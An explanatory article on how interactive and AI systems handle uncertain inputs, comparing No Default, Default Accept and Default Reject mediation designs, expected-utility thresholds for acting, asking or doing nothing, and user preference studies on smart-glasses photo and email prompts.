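# Default actions for uncertain AI decisions: no default, default accept and default reject

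## What are the three ways to handle an uncertain input?

When a computer system is uncertain what a user means by a gesture, glance, spoken phrase or loosely worded request, it can ask and wait for an answer, carry out the action unless the user objects, or drop the action unless the user confirms it. *XR Input Error Mediation for Hand-Based Input* (Lin, Lafreniere and colleagues, 2023) calls these designs No Default, Default Accept and Default Reject. They differ mainly in what happens when the user doesn't answer.

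A guest at a wedding party is wearing smart glasses with a camera. The guest lifts a hand and brings finger and thumb together, which could be the gesture for taking a photo or the start of reaching for a drink. The software estimates a 60% chance that the guest wants a photo. If it takes one when the guest only wanted the drink, the shutter sounds during somebody's speech, but if it does nothing when the guest did want a photo, the guest misses the picture.

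### Confidence, threshold and the two errors

The raised hand is an ambiguous input, which means the system can interpret it in more than one way, including as no request at all. The system's confidence, here 0.6, is its estimate of the probability that the user wants the action. A threshold is the confidence at which the system changes its response. The simplest design has a single threshold. The glasses take the photo if confidence is at or above the threshold and do nothing if it is below.

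Such a design can go wrong in two ways. In a false accept (a false positive), the system acts when the user did not want it to. In a false reject (a false negative), the system does not act when the user wanted it to. Lin and colleagues, who study hand gestures for extended reality (XR, which includes virtual and augmented reality devices), define these errors more narrowly, as detecting a gesture nobody intended and missing one that somebody did. The wider definitions above also cover systems that propose an action without any gesture, such as the same study's imaginary office application, which suggests sending an email because of a calendar entry.

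Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the glasses register ten possible photo requests in an evening. The wearer wanted a photo in five cases, and the software gave these confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35. The other five were stray movements, with confidences of 0.75, 0.45, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Photos taken | False accepts | False rejects |
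|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the threshold can only remove photos. This reduces false accepts by removing photos the wearer did not want, but increases false rejects by removing some the wearer did want. No threshold can eliminate both errors while a stray movement scores 0.75 and a real request scores 0.35. A better recogniser would separate their scores. Without one, the software needs more information, and the wearer of the glasses is the obvious person to supply it.

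Mediation is the exchange between user and system that settles what an ambiguous input meant. It requires two thresholds instead of one. With thresholds of 0.30 and 0.80, the glasses in the example would immediately take two photos (both wanted), ignore three movements (all stray) and ask the wearer about the remaining five. If the wearer answers all five, no errors remain. The right gap between the thresholds depends on how harmful each error is and how disruptive each interruption is. Mediation starts only when the system's confidence falls between the thresholds, so if the software gives a scratch of the nose a confidence of 0.95, it takes the picture without asking.

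### How often input goes wrong

Input errors are still common. In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing*, Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026) had 69 people select highlighted targets on a screen, by "hand" in some blocks and by "gaze" in others. The error rate was 1.8% for hand and 19.1% for gaze.

Errors were slips, misses or timeouts. A slip was an unintended activation. In the gaze blocks, a cursor that rested on a target for half a second selected it, whether or not the user meant to. A miss was a selection attempt that didn't land on the target, and a timeout was a trial with no response within six seconds. Slips made up 99.2% of the gaze errors, and misses made up 95.7% of the hand errors; timeouts accounted for the rest. A slip is a false accept in the terms used above. A miss is closer to a false reject, since the user tried to select something and failed, but the cause was the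 user's aim rather than the system's interpretation of it.

The "Midas Touch" of the title is an old name for the problem in eye control that looking at something also selects it. Dastgheib and Pourmahdian also tried hiding the less important parts of the display when a participant's performance dropped. Gaze errors fell only to 18.2%, and nearly all of them were still slips. Simplifying the display did little to separate looking from choosing, and for that problem they recommend a step that establishes the user's intent, such as a confirmation.

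These figures come from simulated headset input. Participants sat at their own computers and used an ordinary mouse for "hand" input. For "gaze" input, they used the same mouse with software that froze the cursor during fast movements, made it tremble during slow ones and added a lag. A mouse on a desk is steadier than a hand in the air, so the 1.8% figure probably makes hand tracking look more accurate than it is. The gaze figure depends on how well the simulation imitates a real eye tracker. The difference in the type of error is more useful, because it suggests that the same glasses could produce more false accepts with one kind of input and more false rejects with another.

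### No Default, Default Accept and Default Reject

Lin and colleagues wanted to find out whether people's preferences among the three designs change with how serious an error would be. They built all three as clickable prototypes for a web survey, and later built two of the survey's photo scenarios in virtual reality. In the photo version, each design comes after the prompt "Take a Photo?".

Under No Default, the wearer sees a dialog asking for confirmation, with an accept button below it on the left and a reject button on the right. Pressing accept takes the photo, and pressing reject cancels it. There is no timer, so the glasses wait until the wearer presses one of the buttons. Lin and colleagues compare this design to the modal dialog box of desktop software, which blocks all further action until the user responds, so an unanswered question can hold up whatever else the wearer was doing.

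Default Accept starts a countdown. The accept button is longer than usual and contains a progress bar labeled "Taking a Photo" that fills from left to right. Beside it is a reject button of normal size. The wearer can take the photo by pressing accept or letting the bar fill, or prevent it by pressing reject before the bar is full. The time the bar takes to fill is the response window, which is how long a user has to answer before the default takes effect.

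Default Reject puts the progress bar in the reject button. A wearer who does not want the photo can press reject or let the bar fill, and one who does want it has to press accept before the bar fills. Lin and colleagues compare this to dwell selection, in which a pointer or gaze has to rest on a button for a while before it counts. In both cases, nothing happens without enough evidence of intent.

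| Design | Wanted, user answers in time | Wanted, user stays silent | Unwanted, user answers in time | Unwanted, user stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Default | Photo | No photo while the question stays open; a false reject if the moment passes | No photo | No photo, but the question stays open and may block other tasks |
| Default Accept | Photo | Photo when the timer ends | No photo | Photo when the timer ends: false accept |
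| Default Reject | Photo | No photo: false reject | No photo | No photo |

All three designs give the same result when the user answers in time. Every error in the table occurs when the user stays silent, so choosing a design means deciding how to treat users who do not answer. The system cannot detect whether a silent user is content with the default, is driving, has their hands full or never noticed the prompt.

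No Default avoids false accepts entirely, as long as the system reads the answers correctly. When the user wants the action but doesn't answer, the harm depends on the task. An email that waits ten minutes for confirmation is usually just late, but a firework can no longer be photographed. The designs also differ in how often the wearer has to answer. If the system prompts the wearer 100 times at an accurate confidence of 0.6, the wearer wants 60 of the photos and doesn't want the other 40. To get the right result every time, the wearer has to answer 100 times under No Default, 40 times under Default Accept (to stop the unwanted photos) and 60 times under Default Reject (to accept the wanted ones).

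People will not give all of those answers. The timely correction rate is the share of wrong defaults that users override within the response window. If the wearer stops 30 of the 40 unwanted photos under Default Accept, the rate is 75% and ten false accepts remain. At the same rate under Default Reject, the wearer saves 45 of the 60 wanted photos and loses 15. However, the rate may differ between the two designs, and it may change with a shorter timer.

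The table also holds only if the system recognizes the user's answer correctly. In the virtual reality version, participants pressed the buttons by pointing and pinching, so their answers went through the same kind of recognition that had caused the doubt. Lin and colleagues warn that gaze may be poorly suited to mediation because mediation needs input of high certainty. The slips in the pointing study suggest that a wearer who rests their eyes on the accept button while deciding may press it by accident.

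### Undo and lists of interpretations

Default Accept differs from acting at once and offering an undo button, though the two can look much alike on the screen. Under Default Accept, the camera takes the picture only when the timer ends, so if the wearer rejects it in time, there is no picture and no shutter sound. With undo, the camera takes the picture immediately, and the wearer can delete it only after the guests have heard the shutter.

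Lin and colleagues compare Default Accept to the undo button that appears just after a user sends an email. The comparison fits Gmail, which holds the message for a few seconds so that the button can stop it before it leaves, but not an undo that tries to recall a message from someone else's inbox.

Waiting for an answer can miss a short moment, since the firework may fade before the bar fills. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest a mixed approach for camera applications: take the picture immediately, store it temporarily, and save or discard it once the wearer has answered. The designer still has to choose a default for the stored picture in case the wearer doesn't answer. The shutter sound would also have to be delayed, or guests would hear it before the wearer answers, but taking the picture silently raises the privacy problem that the sound was meant to prevent.

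A list of likely interpretations, often called an n-best list, is used to determine which of several actions the user meant, such as a photo, a video or a closer view, whereas the three designs above determine only whether the user wants one particular action. A system can correctly detect that the user wants something but choose the wrong action. If the glasses record a video when the wearer wanted a photo, they have made both a false accept and a false reject.

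In their review of earlier systems, Lin and colleagues give the n-best list as an example of No Default, since nothing happens until the user picks an entry. But a list can also have a default. A phone keyboard that offers three words and inserts the most likely one unless the user taps another combines a list with default accept. A designer can choose how many options to show separately from what the system does when the user doesn't respond.

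### Where the idea of mediation comes from

The idea grew out of handwriting and speech recognition. In their 1999 technical report, *Error Correction Techniques for Handwriting, Speech, and Other Ambiguous or Error Prone Systems*, Mankoff and Abowd assumed that some recognition errors will remain however good recognisers become, and that research should therefore address correction. According to Lin and colleagues, Mankoff and Abowd distinguished three approaches: reducing errors, making errors easier to discover, and giving users ways to correct them.

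Two papers by Mankoff, Hudson and Abowd followed in 2000. In one, they extended a user interface toolkit, a set of ready-made parts for building interfaces, so that it could represent an input event as ambiguous. Programmers could then reuse the same component for resolving ambiguity in many applications. In the other, *Interaction Techniques for Ambiguity Resolution in Recognition-Based Interfaces*, they surveyed existing correction techniques, which they called mediation techniques. They found that most relied on either repetition, where the user makes the input again, or choice, where the user picks among alternatives. They also presented a toolkit named OOPS and four new techniques built with it. The designs above use both strategies, since the accept and reject buttons offer a choice, and a wearer who misses the window under Default Reject has to repeat the input.

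This way of building software was slow to spread. Conventional infrastructure still lacked an easy way to handle uncertain input in 2010, according to the abstract of a paper from that year on the *ambiguity* page in the archive of UIST, a conference on interface technology.

Recognition of handwriting usually has the user's attention, because the user is looking at the words as they appear. Anind Dey and Jennifer Mankoff took up the harder case in 2005, in *Designing Mediation for Context-Aware Applications*. A context-aware application acts on sensor readings of where people are and what they are doing, often while those people are walking about and not looking at any screen. Dey and Mankoff offered four guidelines for mediation in such settings:

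- Provide more than one way to mediate, so that a correction can fit what the user is doing.
- Let questions and answers spread over different places and times, for people on the move.
- Choose defaults carefully, so that users have to mediate as little as possible.
- Leave an ambiguity standing until the application cannot go on without settling it.

The later designs depend on the guideline on defaults, which uses a default to spare people questions. The default can be an action or no action, and Default Accept and Default Reject add a timer to these two options. The guideline on leaving ambiguity alone instead favours asking late or not at all. A timer fits poorly with that guideline because it forces a decision even if the application doesn't need one yet.

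Lin and colleagues credit the 2005 article with two systems that used opposite defaults. An in/out board, which displays who is in the building, accepted an identity recogniser's result by default and gave people some time to correct it. An office reminder service took no action by default and marked the reminder "still pending". Each choice reflected the task's expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The difference seems reasonable because a wrong entry on the board misleads colleagues until somebody fixes it, whereas a reminder wrongly marked as done may never reach the person who needed it.

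Neither system fits the later categories exactly. The board accepted the first reading and allowed correction afterwards, which is close to acting at once and offering an undo. The reminder service was milder than Default Reject because it let nothing expire. It left the question open, as No Default does, but didn't block the user with a dialog box.

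## When should a system act, ask or do nothing?

Calculating expected utility led to opposite defaults for the in/out board and the reminder service. The same calculation can settle the earlier decision of whether to involve the user at all. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies it to software that offers help before anyone requests it. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start a task.

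### The threshold between acting and doing nothing

Horvitz begins with a system that can only act or do nothing. The user either wants the action or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. The designer gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how good it is for the user. For the glasses at the wedding, the utilities might be these:

| | Guest wants a photo | Guest does not |
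|---|---|---|
| Take the photo | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

An unwanted photo scores 0 because the shutter sounds in the middle of a speech. A missed photo scores 0.4 because the guest can often raise a hand again.

The glasses cannot tell which column applies. They have only their confidence, p, so Horvitz weights each utility by its probability:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

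EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

With the numbers in the table, acting is worth p and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. The two values are equal when p = 1 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.625. The system should act above this threshold and do nothing below it. In the original example, the confidence p is 0.6, so the glasses should do nothing, because taking a photo is worth 0.60 and doing nothing is worth 0.64.

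The threshold depends only on how harmful the two errors are relative to each other. The harm of each error is the difference between the two entries in one column, which is 1 for a false accept (right-hand column) and 0.6 for a false reject (left-hand column). The threshold is the harm of a false accept divided by the sum of the two harms, or 1/1.6 = 0.625. It would be 0.5 if both errors were equally harmful, and 0.9 if a false accept were nine times as harmful as a false reject.

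### Two thresholds once the system can ask

Horvitz then adds asking as a third option, with its own pair of utilities. Suppose that asking is worth 0.85 if the guest wants the photo and 0.8 if not. In the first case the guest gets the picture a little late, and in the second the guest has to deal with a needless prompt. The expected utility of asking is 0.85p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.05p. This line is almost flat, since a question costs something in both cases but is never disastrous. It crosses the other two lines at these points:

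- Doing nothing and asking are equal when 1 − 0.6p = 0.8 + 0.05p, which gives p = 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31.
- Asking and acting are equal when 0.8 + 0.05p = p, which gives p = 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84.

The glasses should therefore do nothing at a confidence below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.84, and take the photo above 0.84. The old threshold of 0.625 no longer matters, because at that confidence asking is worth 0.83, while taking the photo and doing nothing are each worth only 0.625. At a confidence of 0.6, the glasses should now ask.

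A question is worthwhile only if the burden of asking is small enough. If both utilities of asking fell by more than about 0.21, the line for asking would lie below the point where the lines for acting and doing nothing cross, and the system should never ask.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that offer unrequested help, treats Horvitz's rule as one case of a more general result. There can be any number of options, each with a straight line showing its value at each level of the system's confidence, p. The best option at a given confidence is the one with the highest line. Two lines cross where p equals the difference in their values at p = 0 divided by the difference in their slopes. A designer could add a fourth option, such as preparing a draft for the user to review, and use these crossings to find the range of confidence where it is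 best. An option whose line is never the highest can be left out.

### How context moves the thresholds

The utilities change with the situation. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted action is worse for a user who is deeply focused on another task, so the threshold for acting rises. A larger screen lowers the threshold because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is looking at. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. The table below applies such changes to the wedding example. Some values are negative, but this doesn't matter because only the differences between utilities affect the result.

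| Situation | Change in utility | Threshold without asking | Range in which the system asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 0.625 | 0.31 to 0.84 |
| Costlier unwanted action | Unwanted action falls from 0 to −1 | 0.77 | 0.31 to 0.92 |
| User in a hurry | Missed action falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.21 to 0.84 |
| More disruptive question | Both values of asking fall by 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
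| Busy user, with costlier questions and unwanted actions | Both values of asking fall by 0.1, and unwanted action falls to −1 | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.87 |

When the system can ask, a more harmful false accept moves only the upper threshold, and a more harmful false reject moves only the lower one. A more disruptive question moves both towards the middle. If a designer counts only the greater disruption of questions for busy users, the threshold for acting without permission falls from 0.84 to 0.74, so the people with the least time to spot a mistake get more unrequested actions. The last row corrects this by also counting the greater harm that an unwanted action does to a busy person.

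### LookOut

Horvitz used the rule in LookOut, an assistant added to Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The initial training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked, or acted. When it acted, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

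In the patent *Systems and methods for directing automated services for messaging and scheduling*, Horvitz and Jacobs give the example of a system that creates a calendar entry for noon on Thursday after Bob emails to suggest lunch that day. Their sample thresholds are 0.4 and 0.7, so the system asks for approval when a message has a probability of 0.6.

LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that thresholds chosen by hand still imply a set of utilities. With an upper threshold of 0.7, for instance, the designer assumes that asking instead of acting prevents about 2.3 times as much harm when the user does not want an appointment as it causes when the user does want one (0.7 divided by 0.3).

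In one mode of LookOut, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "not now". If the user was too busy to reply, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without scheduling anything. This is Default Reject with a variable response window. LookOut waited longer when it inferred a higher probability that the user wanted help, or when it heard the user say "hmmm".

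Horvitz also studied when to make the offer. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that this time increased with message length, following an S-shaped curve. LookOut used this curve to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

LookOut was also designed to make mistakes less harmful. When it could not identify a specific day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user do the rest. Under the rule, a less specific action raises the utility of acting wrongly and so lowers the confidence needed to act. LookOut shows that a working product could use the rule, but Horvitz's paper provides little evidence that users were better off, because it doesn't compare people using these thresholds with people using others.

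### Chow's reject option

Pattern recognition had a similar rule much earlier. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best policy for a recogniser that can decline to classify an input. Declining is called the reject option, which is easy to confuse with Default Reject. Chow's recogniser rejects an input as too doubtful to classify, which is closer to asking, whereas a system under Default Reject drops an action.

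*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for when a system should answer a yes-or-no question and when it should decline. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, where c is less than 0.5. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and otherwise declines. If c is 0.2, for example, the system declines when the probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c were above 0.5, the system should never decline, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time and so has an expected penalty of at most 0.5.

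Horvitz's equations give the same thresholds as Chow's rule if a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking is worth 1 − c whether or not the user wants the action. Chow's range is symmetrical around 0.5 because his rule treats both errors as equally bad. Horvitz's equations also let the range fall anywhere else, which suits interfaces better because an unwanted photo and a missed one are rarely equally bad.

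A recogniser may also need to decline an input even when its confidence is high. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs the model cannot reliably tell apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike its training data. A model can be confidently wrong about a new kind of input. This may be why glasses whose training data included no nose scratches give one a confidence of 0.95. The paper describes a separate filter that checks how closely an input resembles the training data before the recogniser processes it.

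### Gesture recognisers with two thresholds

Some gesture recognisers use a middle range without displaying a question. *A Recognition Safety Net* (Negulescu, Ruiz and Lank, 2011) describes one for phones that respond to flicks and flips of the whole device. A movement that meets a tight threshold triggers the command immediately. A movement that meets only a looser threshold does nothing at first, but the phone waits briefly for another. If a second movement meets either threshold in that time, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the recogniser resets.

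People tend to repeat a gesture that fails, and the recogniser treats the repetition as confirmation. If the person does not repeat the gesture, the system does nothing, as under Default Reject, but someone who made a stray movement never sees a prompt. Asking in this way therefore hardly disturbs a user who did not want the action, which in Horvitz's equations lowers the threshold between doing nothing and asking.

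Negulescu and colleagues argue that the looser threshold need not produce many more false accepts. If one stray movement has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting the threshold within a given period, the chance of two doing so is 1 in 100. This assumes that stray movements are independent. Walking repeats the same movement, so the real chance could be considerably higher.

In a pilot study, eight people attempted 1,000 gestures, and the phone recognised 93% of them within 15 seconds. Two loose matches accounted for 65% of the successes, a loose match followed by a tight one for 9%, and a single tight match for the rest. One participant had much more trouble than the others and completed only 70% of the gestures, and 94% of those successes came from two loose matches.

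Katsuragawa, Kamal and Lank (2017), in *Effect of Motion-Gesture Recognizer Error Pattern on User Workload and Behavior*, simulated the recogniser so that a higher recognition rate could not explain why people might like a two-threshold system. While walking, each of their 36 participants performed 50 successful gestures with a single-threshold system and 50 with a two-threshold system. The total number of attempts was the same for both, but one gesture could take up to six attempts with the single-threshold system and never took more than two with the other.

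Participants rated their workload at 29.2 with two thresholds and 34.3 with one. Twenty-two preferred two thresholds, seven preferred one and seven had no preference. In the group with the lowest recognition rate, the two-threshold system always failed on the first attempt and succeeded on the second, yet seven of the 12 people preferred it. Long runs of failure seem to bother people more than the same number of failures spread evenly.

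The simulation was easier to use than a real phone because the second attempt always worked. The study supports the idea of letting users confirm a command by repeating it, but it included no commands triggered by stray movement, so it did not test whether the looser threshold keeps false accepts rare.

### Confidence and utilities in practice

All these rules assume that the system's confidence is calibrated, which means users want the action in 70% of the cases where the system reports 0.7. Suppose the glasses report 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7. They take the photo because 0.9 is above the 0.84 threshold, and the expected utility is 0.70. Asking would have given 0.835. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same objection to Chow's rule, which is optimal only with exact probabilities, and nobody has those in practice.

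Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that a system needs to know only which side of each threshold the probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same action as 0.96. They train classifiers to predict this directly, without estimating the probability itself. However, each classifier is tied to a particular cost, so the method is less convenient when the thresholds change with the user's attention.

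The utilities are also hard to obtain. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much utilities matter for AI agents built on language models. Their agent estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. In the wedding example at a confidence of 0.6, a truthful answer would raise the expected utility from 0.64 to 1, a gain of 0.36 before the penalty. Subtracting the average penalty of 0.17 leaves a gain of 0.19.

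Dong and colleagues compared this method with an agent that keeps asking until its confidence reaches a fixed threshold. In a guessing game run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best fixed threshold was 0.9 when each question carried a penalty of 0.01, but 0.5 when the penalty was 0.10. A threshold tuned for one situation can therefore be badly wrong for another. In the table above, a more disruptive question also lowers the threshold for acting.

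Calculating the value of each question did better than the best tuned alternative when the penalty for asking was 0.05 or less. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the alternative, and at 0.20 it did worse than never asking. Calibration was also poorer for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. The penalty was a fixed amount chosen for the experiment, so the results show how to use a known penalty but not how to measure the burden an interruption places on a real person.

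A fixed threshold is not right for every action, even when the probabilities and utilities are accurate. Tang and colleagues note that two suggestions can be equally likely to be needed while one is of poor quality or carries more risk. They also include the value of waiting, since a system that stays silent now can observe more and step in later. In Horvitz's equations, doing nothing is final, although LookOut delayed its offers. Tang and colleagues keep permission separate from the calculation, so the system may consider an action only if the user has authorised it, however useful it seems.

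### What asking is worth when nobody answers

The rule gives asking one value if the user wants the action and another if not, but asking can lead to several outcomes. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a person who supervises several AI agents and is only sometimes available. Their model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time spent answering and for each period of delay. A question stays open until the person answers or the agent finds the information itself, and the agent can work on other parts of the task in the meantime.

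Under these conditions, an agent's uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether it should ask. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. Which question the person should answer next also depends on all the other questions waiting. Wang and colleagues assume that an available person answers correctly, so their model covers delay but not a person who sees the question and ignores it.

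Horvitz's equations have no term for silence either. The value of 0.85 for asking about a wanted photo is reasonable if the guest always answers. Suppose a third of guests who want the photo miss the prompt, and the glasses then don't take it. The outcome for those guests is worth 0.4, which lowers the average to 0.70, and the glasses should then ask only when the probability that the guest wants the photo is between 0.40 and 0.73, a narrower range than before. If the glasses took the photo after a silence, the value of asking would rise for guests who wanted it and fall for those who didn't. A designer therefore has to choose one of the three defaults that Lin and colleagues describe before the utilities of asking can be calculated, and which default is best depends partly on how many users answer in time.

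## Which of the three designs do users prefer?

People can dislike a design even if it produces few errors. A question that waits for an answer interrupts the user even when it prevents a mistake, and a countdown can feel stressful even to someone who always responds in time. Lin and colleagues asked people which of the three designs they would want, first in a web survey and then in a headset study. They presented both studies in 2023 at ISMAR, a conference on mixed and augmented reality. These appear to be the only studies that compare all three designs directly.

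### How the two studies worked

The web survey had 224 respondents, and Lin and colleagues analysed the answers of 204. Of these, 99 considered smart glasses that might take a photo, and 105 considered an office application that might send an email. Each task had three scenarios with different levels of social and time stress. For instance, an unwanted photo at a wedding could disturb the other guests, and a user has only a few seconds to photograph a firework.

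Respondents tried a clickable prototype of each design. They rated how frustrating, easy and helpful each one was and whether they would use it, then ranked all three. The prototypes didn't take pictures or send emails, so respondents had to imagine the consequences of a mistake.

In the second study, 18 people used the photo prompts unsupervised in a virtual reality headset. They watched a 360-degree scene of a fireworks display or a wedding and answered with their hands instead of clicking on a web page. This made the situation more vivid and their answers more like those a real headset would require. However, the wedding guests were recorded, so an unwanted photo could not disturb them.

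### What people ranked first

| Study and scenario | Most popular design | Share who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: two photo scenarios where an unwanted photo would do little harm | Default Accept | 56% and 57% |
| Survey: photo at a wedding | Default Reject | 47% |
| Survey: three email scenarios | No Default | 48% to 60% |
| Headset: photo of fireworks | Default Accept | 56% |
| Headset: photo at a wedding | No Default | 56% |

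Each design came first in at least one scenario. Opinions differed most about Default Accept, which more than half of respondents ranked first in two of the photo scenarios. In each email scenario, between 59% and 73% ranked it last.

Two differences between the tasks could explain this. An email reaches another person and is hard to take back, whereas the owner of an unwanted photo can usually delete it. The glasses also respond to a hand movement that may have been a request, while the office application makes its offer because of a calendar entry, when the user may not have been thinking about email. People may be less willing to let silence count as consent when they did nothing to start the exchange. The survey can't separate these explanations because the tasks differed in both ways at once.

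Lin and colleagues conclude that the context within a task affects how serious people think each error is, and so which design they prefer. The photo results support this more than the email results do. No Default was the preferred design in all three email scenarios, so the different levels of stress changed only the size of its lead. In the photo task, the preferred design differed between the fireworks and the wedding in both studies.

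However, the effects in the photo rankings were small because respondents often disagreed about the order of the designs. Default Reject was the most common first choice in the wedding scenario, at 47%, but more than half of respondents preferred another design. With 99 respondents, that share has a margin of error of at least about ten percentage points. Respondents also disagreed where the results were clearer. A designer who chose the most popular design for each scenario in the survey would still give 40% to 53% of people a design they had ranked second or third.

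### How much the headset study adds

With only 18 participants, 56% is ten people. If they had ranked the designs at random, one design or another would still get ten or more first places about 13% of the time.

For the fireworks, nobody ranked Default Reject first. If people had ranked the three designs at random, there would be only about a 0.2% chance of any design getting no first places, so this is good evidence that people don't want a camera to drop the photo if they fail to answer during a fireworks display. The 44% of first places that didn't go to Default Accept must have gone to No Default. Default Accept therefore led by only ten people to eight, which is weak evidence that people prefer a countdown to a question that waits.

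At the wedding, the difference between the rankings was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). If participants had no overall preference, differences at least this large would appear about one time in five. The headset study therefore doesn't confirm the survey's preference for Default Reject or show that No Default is better.

Chance alone could explain why the two studies had different winners at the wedding. The countdown may also have felt different in the headset, where pointing at a floating button and pinching usually takes longer than clicking on one, so the same timer leaves less time to decide. That would make Default Reject less attractive to people who wanted the photo, because they have to press accept before the time runs out. No Default requires the same press but has no deadline. This explanation would also fit the failure of Default Reject at the fireworks, but Lin and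 colleagues did not compare timers of different lengths, which would be needed to test it.

### Costs and reasons behind the rankings

Lin and colleagues identify three patterns in how people weighed the two errors:

- People tended to prefer Default Accept when a false accept was cheap compared with a false reject. An extra picture of the sky does little harm, but the firework will not come back.
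- They tended to prefer Default Reject when a false accept was the more costly error. A guest at a wedding may be willing to lose a picture to avoid disturbing the ceremony.
- They tended to prefer No Default when both errors were costly. An email sent by mistake can embarrass the sender, and one that never goes out can leave a colleague waiting.

In the first two patterns, people chose the design in which not responding would lead to the error they minded less. In the third, people found neither error acceptable and preferred to answer every time.

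These patterns concern the drawbacks people perceive, which can differ between two people in the same scene. One wedding guest may dread the sound of the shutter, while another may worry about missing pictures they promised the couple. These differences may be one reason so many people disagreed with the most popular choice.

Respondents also gave reasons related more to the experience of answering. Those who favoured No Default liked the control and the lack of time pressure. Those who favoured Default Accept liked that it took no effort. Those who favoured Default Reject said they would be ready to answer if they had intended the action.

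Default Accept saves more effort the more often the system is right. In the earlier example of 100 prompts at a confidence of 0.6, the user has to make 40 corrections under Default Accept and 60 under Default Reject. At a confidence of 0.9, the figures are 10 and 90. At 0.4, they are 60 and 40, so Default Accept requires more corrections. Lin and colleagues varied the user's situation, so their rankings do not show at what confidence people would stop finding Default Accept convenient.

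The argument for Default Reject depends on people being more likely to notice a prompt when they want the photo. Someone who has just made the photo gesture is probably watching for a response and can press accept quickly, while someone who was only reaching for a drink may not notice the prompt, and under Default Reject doesn't need to. As an invented example, suppose that in the same 100 prompts, people answer in time 95% of the time when they want the photo but only 60% when they don't. Default Reject would lose 3 of the 60 wanted photos, while Default Accept would take 16 of the 40 unwanted ones. Default Reject could therefore make fewer errors even when most prompts are correct.

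This advantage mostly disappears when the system starts the exchange. People aren't watching for an unexpected offer to send an email, even if they would want the email sent. This may partly explain why Default Reject was not the most preferred design in any of the email scenarios, although Lin and colleagues' data cannot confirm it.

### Limits of the rankings

The survey's main weakness is that respondents had to imagine the consequences. *Investigating Cross-Modal Approaches for Evaluating Error Acceptability of a Recognition-Based Input Technique* (2022) gives some idea of what this kind of method can capture. It explored cheaper ways to learn how people would react to recognition errors when using gestures in virtual reality. The first experiment presented errors in a gesture-driven game and a drawing application through written descriptions, videos and an interactive touchscreen simulation.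 Videos conveyed well how the errors unfolded, while interactive versions reproduced the effort and frustration of dealing with them. A second experiment compared the touchscreen simulation with full virtual reality and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

Respondents to the photo and email survey could click the prompts, so they could probably judge how tiresome it was to press a button or race a countdown. But they had to imagine the harm of a mistake from the scenario. Their ratings of frustration and ease are therefore likely to be more reliable than their sense of how bad an unwanted photo or email would be, and the three cost patterns depend on that sense of harm.

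People also tried the designs only briefly, while someone who owns smart glasses might see such prompts every day. A person who chose No Default in the survey for its control might feel differently after answering many prompts. Default Accept could also lose supporters after it lets through a few unwanted photos.

How the two timed designs behave depends on the length of the countdown. With a very short timer, Default Accept is almost the same as acting immediately, and Default Reject is almost the same as ignoring the input. A very long timer makes both more like No Default, since the question stays open until the user answers it. Lin and colleagues' results apply to countdowns like those in their prototypes, and a few more seconds might have changed users' order of preference.

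The prototypes also looked different, so some people may have been responding to the moving bar or the button sizes as much as to what would happen if they did nothing. Testing a version of No Default with the same button sizes would help separate the effect of appearance from the effect of the default.

The studies measured which design people preferred, but a preferred design can still lead to more mistakes. A person who likes Default Accept because it takes no effort might be watching the fireworks, miss the prompt, and let the glasses take an unwanted photo. Survey respondents were unlikely to overlook the prompt because they were there to evaluate it.

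### Measuring errors as well as preference

Severitt, Castner and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Error Prevention System for Gaze-Based Interaction in Virtual Reality*, tested a system designed to catch unintended selections made by eye. They recruited 41 people, but four dropped out because of technical problems. Most of the remaining 37 had little or no experience of virtual reality.

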